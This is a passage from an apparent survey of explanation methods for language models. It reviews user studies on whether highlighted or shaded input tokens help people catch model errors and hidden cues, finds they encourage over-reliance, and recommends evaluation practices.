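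The researchers collected 120 responses, 60 to arithmetic problems and 60 to questions about a passage. Half of the responses in each group were correct. The researchers made a second copy of every response without the highlights. They asked 63 students to judge ten responses each, with at most two minutes per response and no scratch paper or outside help. Each student saw either only highlighted responses or only plain ones.

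| Display | Average time | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Without highlights | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut the time students took by about a quarter. They also made students more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. With highlights, students accepted 84.5% of the correct answers and 45.2% of the wrong ones, a gap of 39 points, compared with 51 points without highlights. The highlights therefore made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

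The effect of highlights on people's overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. At the rates in the table, people with highlights would wrongly reject 14 correct answers and accept 4.5 wrong ones. Without highlights, they would reject 19 and accept 2.8. Highlights reduce total mistakes from about 22 to 18.5, although people accept more wrong answers. If the model is right less than about 75% of the time, highlights increase total mistakes.

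Nguyen and colleagues make a similar calculation for 17 sets of questions and estimate an average gain of 3.3 points, because most of the models they tested were right at least 80% of the time. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone who rejects a correct medical answer may lose a few minutes checking it, but accepting a wrong one could harm a patient.

Part of the difference between students with and without highlights could also come from how the researchers scored people who ran out of time. They counted these people as judging the model's answer "incorrect", reasoning that a person who can't verify an answer in two minutes probably has little confidence in it. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. The scoring rule would then lower their accuracy when the model was right and raise it when the model was wrong, which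 is the pattern in the table.

Individual scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. If the two groups were about equal in size, the gain on correct answers is small enough to be chance, but the loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

Two of the researchers' examples, in which students accepted wrong answers, show how highlights can hide an error. In a passage about an American football game, the model highlighted two of a kicker's three field goals and answered "two" instead of "three". Readers who look only at the highlights have no reason to search for the third. In the other example, the model used the right facts but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can show where the 241 came from, but not whether the multiplication is correct.

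The model generates these highlights, and nobody tested whether its answers depended on the highlighted facts. The experiment therefore measures how useful the highlights are, not how faithful. Other research has found mixed agreement between the information models cite and the effects of removing it. In the train example, a model could highlight "Saturday" because the word looks relevant, even if the word did not affect its answer. A faithful selection would have left "Saturday" out, and that omission would have been the reader's one clue that the model had not used it.

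When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, the models' accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on average but stayed 1.2 points above the accuracy without tags. Writing tags apparently changes how a model works through a question, but this doesn't show that the model relied on the facts it tagged. To test whether faithful highlights would help people catch more errors, researchers would need a third group of students who see highlights based on actual removals.

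### Finding a cue that nobody was looking for

A model may give correct answers for bad reasons. Unlike researchers who plant a cue to test a scoring method, people who check a model for such reasons don't know in advance what they will find. They also need to see a pattern across many texts, because a strange word in one selection may be an accident.

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a tool for a related task that selects words from outputs rather than from the prompt. Spotlight compares many outputs from two prompts or two models and finds words that are systematically more common in one group. When a Llama model wrote stories about a day in a doctor's life, 73% of the doctors were women, but 99% were men when the prompt called the doctor Smith. Spotlight drew attention to this change by listing "He" and "he" among the words that had become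 more common.

The researchers knew which part of the prompt they had changed and were looking for its effect, whereas someone who inspects selected input tokens already has the output and is trying to find what caused it.

Fifty crowdworkers also took part in a test of whether the word lists help people. Each participant compared two groups of ten short texts and described the differences between them. In one task, the texts were about a Dr. Smith and a Dr. Li, who differed in gender. In the other, they were about harvests in Kansas and Kenya, and the difference was between corn and beans or maize. Without help, fewer than 60% of the participants noticed the difference in gender, and only 25% noticed the crops. Seeing the relevant words made people more likely to find the difference, especially in the harder crop task.

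Fifty-four percent of participants also reported differences in the farming texts that weren't systematic. People can therefore see patterns in random variation even when they have only 20 short texts. Similarly, a few odd selections in highlighted prompts might convince a person that the model has a bias.

The experiment used only word lists that pointed to a real difference, so it doesn't show whether people would reject a misleading list. In practice, a person looking for unknown cues would see some selections that reveal a problem and many that don't. The result is encouraging for tools that summarise many texts, but it is only indirect evidence that highlighted input tokens help people discover cues.

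### Trust without understanding

A common objection to selected tokens is that a short, tidy selection makes people trust a model more without helping them understand it. This can lead to over-reliance, where people accept a model's answers even when they are wrong. The highlighted responses are direct evidence for this objection, since students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without them.

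Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well explanations showed the reasons for a model's behaviour. The ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped people anticipate how a change to the input would affect the model's output. Participants rated composite explanations among the best, although these didn't clearly improve people's predictions.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company to judge explanations from MExGen, their method for scoring parts of a prompt. Participants saw news articles, summaries written by a small model and shaded versions of the articles. For each pair of shaded articles, they chose the one that better explained how the model had produced the summary and said which one they preferred.

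Participants judged MExGen's variant of LIME to be significantly more faithful than its variant of SHAP. In removal tests on the same model and collection of articles, the two scored almost the same, at 13.6 and 13.8 (higher is better). An older version of SHAP scored only 9.4, but participants didn't judge it significantly less faithful than either variant, and if anything leaned towards it over MExGen's SHAP variant. The participants didn't pick up the largest difference in the automated tests, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the user study agrees with those tests.

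The participants also preferred scores based on the similarity between summaries over scores based on the model's probabilities, by 64% to 31%. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge, the study measures perception and not necessarily faithfulness, so this preference doesn't show that similarity is the better measure. A majority of 56% preferred a mixture of sentences and phrases over whole sentences, but that majority wasn't significant.

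Better presentation and training might answer the objection by reducing over-reliance. Schuff and colleagues showed that software can correct some misreadings, but a person who reads every shade accurately can still accept a wrong answer, especially if the model chose the highlights itself. The evidence for training is weaker. The students who judged highlighted responses accepted almost half of the wrong answers, even after instructions, an example and two practice questions. That was only an introduction to the task, and a longer course with feedback on mistakes, or a warning that highlighted answers are often wrong, might work better.

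A more modest reply is that some over-reliance is acceptable when errors do little harm and the model is usually right, because the time saved may outweigh the additional mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for checking homework, but it doesn't answer the objection for medicine or law. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that highlights can create a false sense of reliability in high-stakes work.

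### Practices that the evidence supports

Developers should test a display by giving people the task it is meant to help with. Hase and Bansal provide a good example for tests of prediction. They use new inputs, measure people's performance before showing explanations, and include enough cases where the model is wrong. Adding a control group that sees the same examples twice without explanations would make the test stronger. Asking people which display they like is much easier, but results from Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest it can miss large differences in faithfulness.

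If the purpose is to catch errors, developers should report how people do on correct and incorrect answers separately, as Nguyen and colleagues did. An average over mostly correct answers would have made their highlights look like a clear improvement. Developers should also count unfinished judgements separately, so that running out of time isn't mistaken for scepticism.

The highlight experiment also supports keeping the full text available, because readers need it to find facts that the highlights omit. A label should show whether the highlights come from removing text or from the model itself. For important decisions, Nguyen and colleagues recommend further safeguards, such as independent verification and human review. A reader could start by checking the unmarked text for a fact that would change the answer.

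Shaded scores need testing with the people who will use them, as Schuff and colleagues recommend. One simple test is to shade some texts at random and ask people how important each word looks. If they rate long and short words with the same shade differently, the display needs correcting before anyone uses it to judge a model.

People looking for unknown cues should compare many texts and use software to separate systematic differences from chance, as Hedderich and colleagues did. If they find a suspicious word, they can then change it in a new set of prompts and see whether the outputs change. For example, if the name "Smith" seems to make the model treat doctors as men, they can try other surnames before deciding what the model is responding to.
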